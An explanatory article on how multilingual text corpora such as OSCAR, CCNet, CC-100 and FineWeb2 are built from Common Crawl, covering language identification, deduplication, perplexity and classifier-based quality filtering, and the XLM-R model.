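# CCNet, CC-100, OSCAR and XLM-R: building multilingual text corpora from Common Crawl

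## Sorting Common Crawl by language: the archive, the classifier and OSCAR

Common Crawl is a non-profit foundation that copies pages from the public web and gives the copies away. Its archive mixes text in all languages. From 2019 on, two groups of researchers used software to sort that text into monolingual corpora, collections that are each meant to be in one language. A group at Facebook AI built CCNet and CC-100, and trained XLM-R, a single language model for a hundred languages, on CC-100. A group at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, built OSCAR. Sorting the text requires a program to guess the language of each line or page, a task known as language identification, and the guesses are good for large languages but often very bad for small ones.

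Common Crawl publishes its archive in periodic releases, or snapshots. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's snapshot contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, totaling 360 tebibytes uncompressed. Each snapshot comes in three formats. WARC files contain the pages as the web servers sent them, including the HTML, and take up about 85 tebibytes compressed. WAT files contain metadata. WET files contain only the plain text of each page under a short header, and are by far the smallest at under 6 tebibytes. This text still includes menus, button labels and cookie notices, so it is far from clean prose.

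The demand for this text came from language models. In pretraining, the first and general stage of training, a model learns to predict parts of a large amount of raw text, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Encoder models such as Google's BERT learn to fill in hidden words, and people use them to analyse text, for example to tag parts of speech, rather than to write it. Ortiz Suárez, Sagot and Romary introduced OSCAR in the 2019 paper *Asynchronous Pipeline for Processing Huge Corpora on Medium to Low Resource Infrastructures*. They report that BERT's developers used 3.3 billion words of English Wikipedia and books, and that the developers of an earlier model, ELMo, used 5.5 billion tokens of news and Wikipedia. For other languages the usual source was Wikipedia alone, which is free but tiny in most languages. A language with little digital text is called a low-resource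 language, however many people speak it.

Common Crawl has far more text than Wikipedia, but its text is also unevenly distributed across languages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, a 2023 account of the web text used to train the language model Falcon, reports that 58.2% of the documents in its processed Common Crawl data were in English. Russian came second. Hindi, the third most spoken language in the world, was not among the twenty largest languages after English. Common Crawl publishes its own figures, using a program called CLD2 to identify the main language of each HTML page. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* uses the August 2026 figures to list 122 language codes that each account for less than 0.1% of the pages. Gujarati, with some 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127%, or roughly 270,000 pages. Keenable generated the list automatically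 and labels it preliminary. All such percentages depend on the program used to identify the languages, so Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) advise readers in *Language ID in the Wild* to treat them with caution.

### The fastText identifier

CCNet and OSCAR both rely on a small classifier that Grave and colleagues at Facebook built for *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (2018). It uses fastText, Facebook's open software for classifying text, and distinguishes 176 languages. According to Ortiz Suárez and colleagues, it was trained on 400 million tokens from Wikipedia and sentences from Tatoeba, a website where volunteers collect sentences and their translations.

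The classifier first cuts a line into overlapping fragments of a few characters. The German word "schön" yields "sc", "ch", "sch" and so on. Every fragment has its own vector, a list of numbers that the classifier learned in training, and the classifier averages the vectors of all fragments in the line. It then multiplies the average by a table of weights, which gives one score for each of the 176 languages, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The language with the highest probability becomes the label. In symbols, the probabilities are f(BAx), where x records how often each fragment occurs (scaled to the length of the line), A holds the fragment vectors, B holds the weights of the languages and f is softmax. Training adjusts A and B so as to minimise

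−(1/N) Σ yₙ log f(BAxₙ),

where N is the number of training examples and yₙ marks the correct language of example n. The sum is small when the classifier gives high probability to the correct languages.

All this takes very little computation, which matters with billions of lines. But averaging discards the order of the fragments, so a few frequent ones can decide the result. The classifier can also only choose among its 176 languages, so it gives a line in any other language a wrong label, to which it assigns a low probability at best and a high one at worst.

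Grave and colleagues labelled each line separately because some pages contain several languages. If a German page carries an English cookie notice, the notice goes to the English corpus and the rest to the German one. This makes both corpora purer, but it splits the page, and a short line gives the classifier little text to work with. Labelling the whole page keeps it intact but puts the English notice in the German corpus. CCNet labels whole pages, as does Common Crawl, which since August 2018 has recorded up to three languages per page in its index and WARC metadata.

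### OSCAR

The first OSCAR is the simplest of these corpora, because Ortiz Suárez and colleagues at Inria sorted the text by language and did little else to it. They started from the November 2018 snapshot, which held more than 20 terabytes of plain text in over 50,000 WET files. Grave and colleagues had published word vectors made from an earlier snapshot, but never the sorted text itself, and their software needed fast storage. The Inria team rewrote that software for ordinary hard disks and named it goclassy. On their machine, it cut the time for classifying and filtering a sample of 200 files from 31 minutes to 15.

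Their software drops short lines before the classifier runs, since these are mostly menus and buttons. Grave and colleagues had kept only lines longer than 100 bytes, but the Inria group counted characters instead. UTF-8, the standard encoding for web text, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Under the byte rule, an English line needed more than 100 letters to pass, a Russian line about 50 and a Hindi line 34, so much more junk text got into the Hindi corpus than into the English one. Counting characters sets the same minimum length for every script, though that minimum is high for Chinese, where 100 characters make a long passage.

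fastText then identifies the language of each surviving line, and the software appends the line to the file for that language. To remove duplicates, a program computes a numerical fingerprint of every line and drops any line whose fingerprint has already occurred. According to the OSCAR project's published size table, removing repeated lines shrank English from 2.3 to 1.2 terabytes, and Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, from 69,161 words to 874.

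The classifier found text for 166 of the 176 languages, 6.3 terabytes in total before deduplication. English and Russian make up more than half of it. Yoruba has only 8,906 words; Haitian Creole, spoken by some ten million people, has 1,014; and Dimli has 19. The count of 166 includes every language label assigned to at least one line, and dozens of those languages have too little text to train a model on.

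Before publication, the Inria group shuffled the lines of every corpus to avoid copyright problems. Shuffled OSCAR therefore provides a model with single lines instead of continuous text. This was tolerable for the encoder models of 2019, and researchers could ask for an unshuffled copy. CamemBERT, an encoder model for French, was trained only on OSCAR.

In 2020, Ortiz Suárez, Romary and Sagot tested whether crawled text with so little cleaning made better models than Wikipedia. For each of five languages with a medium amount of text, they trained one ELMo model on OSCAR and another on Wikipedia, then compared them at tagging parts of speech and at parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence). According to the abstract on the OSCAR project's page, the OSCAR models did much better despite the noise. They equalled or beat the best earlier results in all five languages, and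 they also beat multilingual BERT, a single model trained on many Wikipedias at once. The quantity and variety of the crawled text evidently mattered more than its noise. The finding covers only languages with a medium amount of text, and there is no reason to extend it to a corpus of a few kilobytes.

### From lines to documents

Inria rewrote the software again in 2021, as Ungoliant, and released OSCAR 21.09, which added metadata but kept the line labels. The next release, 22.01, switched to whole documents. In *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022) wanted text suited to large generative models, which need to learn from continuous prose in order to write it.

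Ungoliant still labels line by line, and leaves a line unlabelled if the classifier's confidence is not above 0.8. The language with the most bytes becomes the candidate for the whole document. Its score is the sum of (bytes × confidence) over the lines in that language, divided by the size of the document in bytes. If the score is at least 0.6, the document enters that language's corpus. Suppose the German page has 1,000 bytes, of which 900 are German at a confidence of 0.95 and 100 are the cookie notice. Its score is 0.855, so the whole page enters the German corpus, including the notice. A separate multilingual corpus takes documents of at least five lines in which the languages are more evenly balanced. With two languages, each has to fill at least a third of the document.

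Ungoliant removes runs of short lines at the top and bottom of a page and discards pages that consist mostly of short lines. Otherwise, Abadji and colleagues label documents rather than delete them, and users decide what to leave out. The labels are "tiny", "short sentences", "header", "footer", "noisy" (too few of the characters are letters) and "adult" (the address is on a blocklist that schools use, which has some 3.7 million entries). They also stopped deduplicating most languages, because removing repeated lines damages song lyrics and forum threads.

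The change shrank the corpora of small languages. The corpus of Alemannic, a group of German dialects that includes Swiss German, fell from 7 megabytes to 360 kilobytes. Abadji and colleagues found about 30 megabytes of lines labeled Alemannic inside documents that Ungoliant had filed under German because most of their lines were classified as German. Some of those lines may be German that the classifier mislabeled, and some of the documents may be entirely Alemannic, but only someone who reads Alemannic could tell.

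Ungoliant has also been used outside the OSCAR releases. To build *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, Kargaran and colleagues combined it with GlotLID, a fastText classifier that covers more than 1,600 language varieties.

### Why rare languages go wrong

Adding more language labels to a classifier does not by itself produce more usable corpora, because even a low false positive rate can fill a rare language's corpus with misclassified pages. In a hypothetical example, a snapshot has 3 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in a rare language. A classifier finds 90% of those pages (its recall) and wrongly assigns 0.01% of all other pages to the language (its false positive rate). It collects 9,000 genuine pages and about 300,000 false ones, so only about 3% of the resulting corpus is in the right language.

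In an ordinary test the same classifier looks superb. Give it 10,000 pages in the rare language and 10,000 others, and it returns 9,000 correct pages and one wrong one. Caswell and colleagues put the difference into a formula. If a language makes up a share x of the web, and the classifier has recall r and false positive rate f, then the genuine share of the corpus, its precision, is

xr / (xr + (1 − x)f).

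When x is tiny, f largely determines how much of the corpus is genuine. For a corpus that is 90% genuine, the classifier in the example could wrongly include only 1,000 of the 3 billion pages, an error rate of one in three million.

Caswell and colleagues at Google ran into this problem. Their classifier for 1,629 languages reached a median F1 of 97.9% on held-out test text (F1 combines precision and recall). They ran a comparable model for 224 languages over about 100 billion documents and had samples from seventeen of the resulting corpora checked by speakers of the relevant languages or closely related ones. In the median corpus, about 5% of the sentences were in the right language.

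The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly across the web, but in the Google crawl they were clustered. Half of the sentences in the "Oromo" corpus contained the English word "essay" at least three times, because "essa" is among the most frequent four-letter sequences in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. Most of the "Chechen" corpus was Russian with a space between every letter. The "Varhadi" corpus came largely from garbled PDF files. Most of the "Uyghur" corpus was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, which the classifier had been trained to recognize only in Cyrillic. The corpus for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, was almost 99% clean, and Dhivehi has its own script. A unique script doesn't guarantee a clean corpus, however, because people online use Cherokee letters to decorate English.

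OSCAR has some of the same problems. Caswell and colleagues found that its Neapolitan corpus consisted entirely of letters separated by spaces and that 88% of its Somali was repeated character strings, though human raters found several other tiny corpora clean. OSCAR's small corpora tend to be nearly empty, while Google's were full of rubbish, because the classifiers were trained differently. The Google team trained its classifier on equal amounts of text per language, so it readily labels text as a rare language. The fastText identifier was trained on unequal amounts and applies those labels less often, so it misses more genuine text in rare languages but mislabels less other text as belonging to them.

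Filtering with word lists improved the results. When the Google team kept only sentences in which at least a fifth of the words were on a list for the language, the share of genuine Oromo rose from 5% to 78%. A larger neural classifier, also trained on the noisy crawl, raised the median share across the seventeen languages to 71%. Results varied for languages closely related to one with much more text on the web. The word list did not help with Bhojpuri, an Indian language close to Hindi, but the neural classifier raised its share from 4% to 83%. Swiss German never got above 16% with either method, and Guinea-Bissau Creole, which resembles Portuguese, stayed at zero.

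### Web text as a test, and a search for needles

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first large public test of language classifiers made of real web text in many languages. More than eighty volunteers, most of them language technology researchers, labelled the language of 373,230 lines from Common Crawl pages, covering 109 languages. The paper evaluates eight widely used classifiers on this test and five older ones. The table gives F1 averaged over the languages each classifier covers, with every language weighted equally. FLORES+ consists of clean, professionally translated sentences.

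| Classifier | FLORES+ | CommonLID (web text) |
|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 |
| fastText (Meta's NLLB model) | 92.2 | 72.6 |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 |
| Franc | 80.4 | 61.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 |

All eight do worse on web text, and GlotLID, the best on clean sentences, loses almost 28 points. Some of the drop may come from the two tests covering different languages (GlotLID's average covers 204 languages on FLORES+ and 96 on CommonLID). The fastText model in the table is newer than the 176-language identifier used for OSCAR, so the scores do not measure OSCAR's labels directly.

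CommonLID probably also overstates the classifiers' accuracy. The team could not ask speakers of a rare language to search random web pages for text in it, so it used existing classifiers, including three of the eight being tested, to select candidate pages. Text that every classifier misses therefore had little chance of entering the test. On all the test sets combined, GlotLID's false positive rate averaged 0.006% over 1,351 languages. If that rate held on a snapshot of 3 billion pages, GlotLID would still wrongly assign an average of about 180,000 pages to each language.

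General-purpose chatbots did not solve the problem when the team tried them. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored close to GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages (91.8 against 93.5) but far below it on African ones (66.6 against 90.6), and it cost much more per line.

Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Languages in Common Crawl Data is a Needles-in-a-Haystack Problem*, search for one target language instead of labelling every page. A search for Mauritian Creole, for example, can quickly discard a page without determining whether it is Dutch or Danish. Their program counts how many distinct words on each page appear on a list of words typical of the target language, using the lists that Caswell and colleagues had released. It immediately discards pages with fewer than five such words, ranks the rest by the count, and passes only those to slower checks.

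They tried this on the French-based Creoles, which take most of their vocabulary from French but have quite different standard spellings. In a mixture of 9,800 French and 200 French Guianese Creole Wikipedia articles, the five-word rule found 158 of the Creole articles and wrongly accepted four French ones. When one word was enough, it found 197 but also accepted more than a thousand French articles. GlotLID found 91% of the Creole articles but took over 200 times as long. On a full snapshot of 2.6 billion pages from December 2024, the word search took between 2 and 4.5 hours on a medium-sized cluster. Kargaran and colleagues had put GlotLID's time on a similar snapshot at 340 hours. Copying and unpacking the snapshot took longer than searching it, about 27 hours.

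The first pass keeps far too much text. For French Guianese Creole, it kept 116 gigabytes out of 21 terabytes, most of it noise, with the useful pages at the top of the ranking. Dent and colleagues found several hundred reliable documents each for Mauritian and Lesser Antillean Creole, while GlotCC had as few as 100 pages for the latter. They also searched the documents rejected from FineWeb-2, a large corpus sorted with GlotLID. For one of the two language codes that cover Lesser Antillean Creole, about 7,400 rejected documents passed the word test, compared with 900 of those FineWeb-2 kept. The team judged most of the documents it recovered to be in the right language or a close relative.

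The method needs a word list for each language, and the language must have distinctive spelling. It fails for Nigerian Pidgin, which has few common words that English lacks. Many entries on the Pidgin list are ordinary English words about crime and pop culture, and in a first trial Dent and colleagues got better coverage only when they searched for short phrases such as "no dey".

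## CCNet: removing repeated text and scoring pages by likeness to Wikipedia

Sorting web text by language still leaves menus, cookie notices and lists of keywords in every corpus. The first OSCAR removed only some of this. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook AI's more thorough pipeline, which deletes paragraphs that recur across pages, identifies the language of each page, and then scores the page by how closely its wording resembles Wikipedia's.

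Facebook ran CCNet on the February 2019 snapshot, which held 24 terabytes of plain text from about 3 billion pages. The run took about nine hours on 5,000 processor cores and produced 1.5 billion pages in 174 languages. The English text came to 532 billion tokens, 120 times the data used for BERT. The Gujarati text came to 190 megabytes, compared with 88 in the Gujarati Wikipedia, and the Burmese text to 440 megabytes, compared with 153 in the Burmese Wikipedia. Facebook released the software and a list of page addresses with their scores, which others could use to rebuild the corpus.

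### Deduplication

CCNet first divides the snapshot into 1,600 files, or shards, of about 1.6 million pages each. It standardizes every paragraph by converting it to lower case, replacing numbers with 0, and removing punctuation and accents, so that "Copyright 2018. All rights reserved." and "copyright 2019, all rights reserved" become identical. It then computes each paragraph's SHA-1 hash and keeps the first 64 bits as a fingerprint, which lets it find repeats by comparing eight-byte numbers instead of whole paragraphs. Repeated paragraphs make up about 70% of the snapshot's text.

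The program holds the fingerprints in memory, which limits how many shards it can compare at once. When Wenzek and colleagues compared paragraphs only within a single shard, 42% of the characters remained. Comparing across 100 shards left 28%. Most repeats therefore turn up within one shard, and adding more shards removes less text for the memory used. They settled on 50 shards at a time, with 1.5 billion distinct fingerprints in 40 gigabytes of memory. This divides the snapshot into 32 blocks that are never compared with one another, so the same paragraph can survive in several of them.

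Grave and colleagues had identified languages first and removed duplicates afterwards. CCNet removes duplicates first because many pages in other languages carry English boilerplate. The classifier may label a short Khmer page with a long English cookie notice as English, or give no language a high enough score to keep the page. Removing the notice first leaves mostly Khmer text to classify. On 1% of the snapshot, the new order increased page counts most for low-resource languages. Many pages in these languages had previously ended up in the English corpus or been discarded.

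The fastText identifier then gives each page its highest-scoring language label. CCNet discards the page if the label's score is 0.5 or lower, though users can change this threshold.

### Perplexity

To score the pages, CCNet uses a language model trained on Wikipedia in the same language. The model reads a text token by token and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. Perplexity summarises these probabilities. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

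(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose the model gives the four tokens of a sentence the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05. Their product is 0.00025, and the perplexity is about 8, roughly the same as if each token were one of eight equally likely options. A list of four keywords with the probabilities 0.01, 0.002, 0.005 and 0.01 has a perplexity of about 178. Low perplexity means the text resembles the model's training text, which here is Wikipedia.

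CCNet uses a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the previous four using counts of token sequences in Wikipedia. Many sequences on the web never occur in Wikipedia, and simple counting would give them a probability of zero. Kneser-Ney smoothing reserves some probability for these sequences and estimates it from shorter ones. For single tokens, it uses the number of different words a token follows rather than how often the token occurs. "Francisco" is common in English but nearly always follows "San", so the model gives it a low probability after other words.

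Such a model is cruder than a neural network, but it is fast enough for billions of pages. Running it took 13% of the computing time in the main processing stage, while splitting text into tokens took 33%.

Wenzek and colleagues trained these models for 48 languages. The other 126 corpora have no perplexity scores, including those for many of the small languages in which wrong language labels do the most damage.

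The score depends on the text used to train the model. *Perplexed by Quality* (2022) trained the same kind of model on harmful pages from OSCAR instead of Wikipedia. Harmful pages then had lower perplexity than harmless ones, and a perplexity cut-off separated the two groups with an F1 of 78.4%. With more training data, the separation was almost perfect.

### Head, middle and tail

For each of the 48 languages, CCNet sorts the pages by perplexity and splits them into three equal parts called the head (lowest perplexity), middle, and tail (highest perplexity).

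Each language needs its own cut-offs because the scores are not comparable across languages. The English model was trained on about 45 times as much Wikipedia text as the Gujarati model, and a model trained on little text tends to give higher perplexities, even to good prose. Wenzek and colleagues found that perplexities were bunched together in some languages and spread out in others, which they attributed to the size of the Wikipedias rather than the quality of the web pages.

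A page's tercile shows only how it ranks against other pages in the same language. If just a tenth of a language's pages were well written, the head would still contain a third of all its pages, and at least 70% of the head would be poor. In a language where nearly all the pages were well written, most of the tail would be good text. The head of the Urdu corpus may therefore be much better or much worse than the head of the English one.

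The parts are not always equal in practice either. For *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran 84 snapshots through CCNet in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The tail received 80.5 billion of the 113.3 billion documents (71%), but 59% of the tokens, because its documents are shorter. The split may be uneven because cut-offs calculated on one snapshot don't necessarily divide another into equal parts.

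### Does the filtering improve models?

Wenzek and colleagues first trained fastText word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, on the head, middle and tail separately. They tested the vectors on semantic analogies, like "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy", and syntactic ones, like "big is to bigger as small is to smaller". In English, the head vectors scored 77.9, the middle vectors 74.2 and the tail vectors 62.0. In Polish, the scores were 65.3, 62.8 and 59.9.

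Text closer to Wikipedia clearly gave better word vectors. Many standard semantic analogies concern capitals and countries, which may favour encyclopaedic text, but this cannot explain the whole gap. In English, the syntactic score fell further from head to tail (from 75.3 to 57.3) than the semantic score did (from 81.2 to 68.1).

The second test used XNLI, a set of sentence pairs in 15 languages. For each pair, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing gives about 33% accuracy. In each of four languages, the team trained one BERT model on Wikipedia and another on CCNet's head for the same number of steps, then trained both further on XNLI examples in that language.

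| Language | Wikipedia text | CCNet text | XNLI accuracy, Wikipedia | XNLI accuracy, CCNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 GB | 21 GB | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| Russian | 5 GB | 21 GB | 73.3 | 76.4 |
| Chinese | 1.1 GB | 17 GB | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| Urdu | 0.1 GB | 2.2 GB | 57.3 | 64.3 |
| Average | | | 72.6 | 75.9 |

The Urdu result is the clearest example of how Common Crawl can help a language with a small Wikipedia. Pretraining on the Urdu Wikipedia was hardly better than no pretraining, while pretraining on the web text added seven points.

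However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of filtering. Outside English, the CCNet sets were between four and about twenty times as large as the Wikipedias, so the gains could come from quantity alone. In English the sizes were similar, but the experiment compared filtered web text with Wikipedia rather than with unfiltered web text. Measuring the effect of filtering would require training a second model on the same amount of randomly chosen web text, which the team did not do with BERT.

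### What the score penalises

A page can have high perplexity because it is junk or because it is good text of a kind that Wikipedia does not contain. Wenzek and colleagues found keyword lists in the tail, but also blog comments written much as people speak and jargon-filled posts from specialist forums. Training a model only on the head would give it less conversational text and more encyclopaedia and news writing.

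Low perplexity can also indicate poor text, because very repetitive text is easy to predict. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which describes a French-centred language model, used CCNet's models to discard badly scanned documents. For some French collections, it kept only passages with a perplexity between 10 and 1,000, which removed both the most and the least predictable text.

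The CCNet team replied to the first objection that they had used perplexity to sort the text and had not deleted any of it for scoring poorly, because some of the tail could be useful for particular applications. In the 48 languages that have a model, every page in the output carries its perplexity, so users can choose their own cut-off. The sample record on PyPI's *cc_net* page, a family's tribute to a dead relative on an American hospice's website, has a perplexity of 255.11.

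This answers the objection for the corpus, but people who train models usually want a smaller, cleaner set. The team trained BERT on only the head. For *CCMatrix*, Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2019) searched ten CCNet snapshots for sentences that translate one another, and kept only documents with low perplexity. They still had 32.7 billion distinct sentences in 38 languages.

### LLaMA and RedPajama

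CCNet has been most widely used for English. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) used it to process five Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020 and kept only the English pages. The resulting text made up 67% of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA models. They removed low-quality pages with CCNet's 5-gram model, which scores pages by their likeness to Wikipedia, and added a classifier that kept pages resembling the sources Wikipedia cites.

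Weber and colleagues rebuilt that training set in the open as RedPajama-V1. They kept the head and middle and discarded the tail, along with its speech-like and specialist text. For RedPajama-V2 they kept all three parts and attached 46 quality measures to each document so that users could choose which documents to use.

They also compared filters by training small English models with 468 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on text from one snapshot without further filtering averaged 36.4 on the benchmarks. Removing near-duplicates and applying DeepMind's Gopher rules, which check features such as word length and repetition, raised the average to 37.6. Two mixtures that combined some of these rules with selection by Wikipedia perplexity scored 37.2 and 37.5. Selecting by perplexity therefore showed no advantage over simple rules, though the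 differences are small.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta removed repeated lines in a way "similar to ccNet" but replaced CCNet's quality scoring with trained classifiers, including a multilingual one based on Llama 2. The CCNet code last changed in April 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, and its repository is now archived.

### FineWeb2: rules fitted to each language

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) does not use perplexity. Its corpus covers 1,868 language-script pairs, drawn from 96 snapshots between 2013 and April 2024. It excludes English, which the earlier FineWeb corpus covers. The software extracts the main text from the HTML instead of using WET files, and GlotLID identifies the language. The minimum confidence for each language is one standard deviation below that language's median score, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9.

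Deduplication works on whole documents and catches near-copies, which CCNet's exact fingerprints miss. The software reduces each document to its set of five-word sequences and computes 14 groups of eight fingerprints from that set. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. If s is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together, the probability of this is

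1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

At an overlap of 75% the method catches 77% of pairs, and at 50% only about 5%.

The remaining filters apply rules, such as limits on repeated words or on the share of lines that end in punctuation. Thresholds set for English may not suit other languages, since words have few characters in Chinese and many in German. The team therefore calculates thresholds for each language from statistics, mostly taken from its Wikipedia. Wikipedia is still a standard, but now for measurable features of a text rather than its choice of words. If more than 10% of a small language's documents contain none of its typical words, the software applies a word-list filter like the one Caswell and colleagues used.

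Finally, the team puts some duplicates back. In French, the rules rejected documents with a moderate number of copies less often than those that had occurred only once or had very many copies. Documents from the groups rejected least often appear up to ten times in the training data. A moderate amount of copying thus seems to be a sign of quality.

To test FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues trained a 1.46-billion-parameter model for each combination of language and corpus. FineWeb2 beat the earlier multilingual corpora, including CC-100, in 11 of 14 languages. Some corpora that specialists had built by hand for a single language did better than FineWeb2. The method also cannot add variety that the source pages lack. In 70% of the 1,868 corpora, more than half the documents come from websites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia.

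### Trained quality classifiers

A perplexity model is trained only on good text, while a quality classifier is trained on both good and ordinary text to tell them apart. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared the two by training English models on text selected in different ways. CCNet-style perplexity filtering gave a benchmark score of 29.0, better than one type of classifier (27.2), but the best result came from a fastText classifier whose good examples were answers to instructions and explanations from a Reddit forum. *Rethinking KenLM* (2024), by contrast, found that a 5-gram model beat fastText when both were trained on the same data. The choice of training examples may matter more than the type of model.

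The objection to perplexity also applies to classifiers. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found well-formed, informative texts that a fastText classifier of this kind gave a 0% chance of being good. The classifier had probably learned to rate news articles, and other text not written as questions and answers, as low quality.

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, used classifiers to filter 20 languages of FineWeb2, producing FineWeb2-HQ. For each language they collected up to 80,000 good examples, mostly exam questions, instructions and chat answers, and an equal number of random web documents. XLM-R turns the first 512 tokens of a document into a list of 768 numbers, which a small neural network scores. For Chinese, German and French, they kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. Models with a billion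 parameters trained on this data needed 15% of the usual training tokens to match the unfiltered baseline on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

That figure makes the gain sound larger than it was. After full training, the French model scored 29.0% on MMLU and the baseline 27.1%, where guessing gives 25%. Training on the selected text gave better results on seven of nine French tests, so the improvement is fairly broad. However, the classifier's examples of good text included MMLU questions. Messmer and colleagues removed web documents that shared 13-word sequences with the tests, and the French advantage remained, but this check cannot rule out that the classifier selects text because it resembles exams.

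*MuRating* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains a single multilingual model to score document quality without using benchmarks as examples. The paper combines four existing quality raters' judgments of which document in an English pair is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o then translates the pairs into 17 other languages, on the assumption that the better document stays better in translation. From these pairs, the model learns to score each document so that the difference between two scores predicts which document is judged better. The model also learns to give a text and its translation the same score.

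Models of 1.2 billion parameters trained on the top 10% averaged 50.96 on multilingual tests, against 48.66 for models trained on a random selection with 50% more data. In the 13 languages that both methods cover, MuRating scored 51.81 and FineWeb2-HQ 48.97. The English raters mostly gave high scores to facts and information, and the method is poor at rating stories and creative writing. MuRating also applies standards learned from English to every language, whereas CCNet compared pages with Wikipedia in their own language.

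Many languages lack enough good examples to train their own classifier. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained one classifier on many languages together. Average accuracy over French, Spanish and Chinese was 38.7% for models trained on unfiltered text, 40.1% when a single-language classifier filtered the text, and 40.8% when the best shared classifier did. Changing only the random choice of the classifier's training examples moved the French result by 0.8 points, so the gain from filtering is better supported than the gain from sharing, which is uncertain. A classifier trained only on Nordic languages selected French text slightly better than the French classifier did (41.5% against 40.9%). The Nordic classifier may have recognised good writing across languages, or only formatting that the examples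 share.

How much text to keep is still an open question. *DAiSy* (2026) applied a multilingual classifier for educational text to six large languages of FineWeb2. Only 1.56% of the documents scored 3 or more on its scale from 0 to 5, whereas CCNet's head contains a third of each language's text by definition. Such a strict filter is workable for large languages, since the documents that passed in those six still contain 39 billion tokens. In Arabic, Turki and colleagues got better results by keeping 56% of the documents than by keeping the best 10% and repeating them ten times. Messmer and colleagues stopped at 20 languages because the number of documents falls quickly beyond them.

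## CC-100 and XLM-R: one hundred languages in one model

Facebook's researchers next applied CCNet's method to a hundred languages. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal et al., 2019) describes the resulting corpus, CC-100, and XLM-R, the encoder model they trained on all of it.

### The corpus

Conneau and colleagues took one snapshot for English and twelve for every other language, which gave languages such as Burmese and Swahili much more text than a single snapshot could. They identified languages by combining fastText with an internal Facebook classifier. They filtered pages by perplexity, as in CCNet, with a language model for each language, but the paper does not give the cut-offs. CC-100 came to about 2.5 terabytes. For low-resource languages, it was on average about a hundred times larger than Wikipedia.

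| Language | Tokens (millions) | Size (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 55,608 | 300.8 |
| Vietnamese | 24,757 | 137.3 |
| German | 10,297 | 66.6 |
| Urdu | 730 | 5.7 |
| Swahili | 275 | 1.6 |
| Basque | 270 | 2.0 |
| Oromo | 8 | 0.1 |

The full list has 100 entries but covers only 93 languages. Bengali, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu each appear once in their own script and once in Latin letters, and Chinese and Burmese also have two entries each. Some of the token counts are unreliable. The figures for Swedish (77.8 million) and Ukrainian (6.5 million) are far too low for languages with so much text and must be misprints. Simplified Chinese has only 259 million tokens in 46.9 gibibytes, probably because the count splits text at spaces, which Chinese does not use.

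The downloadable version of CC-100 is a later reconstruction by the Statistical Machine Translation group at the University of Edinburgh. The group used the page addresses and paragraph numbers that Facebook had published with the CCNet software to extract the text from the January to December 2018 snapshots. The reconstruction depends on CCNet's choice of pages and paragraphs, and the group has not documented any filtering beyond that. For Amharic, Serbian and Georgian, the uncompressed files are within about 10% of the sizes in the paper. The reconstruction also includes 16 languages that the paper does not list, such as Yoruba, Zulu and Quechua. Most of the 16 have no more than a few megabytes of compressed text. Unlike the first OSCAR, the reconstruction keeps paragraphs in their original order.

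The download has no stated licence. The Edinburgh group claims no rights in its own work on the corpus and tells users that Common Crawl's terms of use apply. Neither statement resolves the copyright status of the original pages.

### The model

XLM-R is trained to predict hidden tokens in ordinary text. One version of XLM, Facebook's earlier multilingual model, also learned from a parallel corpus of sentences and their translations. Conneau and colleagues found that longer training on monolingual text did about as well, so XLM-R uses no translations. It also receives no label for the language of a text, which helps it handle text that switches between languages.

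All the languages share one vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, which a program called SentencePiece builds from raw text without separate rules for each language. XLM-R Base has 12 layers and 270 million parameters, and the large model has 24 layers and 550 million. Many of these parameters belong to the vocabulary, because every token needs its own list of numbers (768 in Base, 1,024 in the large model). These lists account for 192 million parameters in Base, or about 70% of the total, and 256 million in the large model.

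The large vocabulary seems to be worth the parameters it uses. When Conneau and colleagues enlarged a test model's vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed its layers to keep the total size constant, average accuracy on XNLI, the sentence-pair test in 15 languages, rose by 2.8 points.

Sharing one model between languages allows cross-lingual transfer. Developers can train XLM-R further on English examples of a task and then use it for the same task in Swahili, without any Swahili examples.

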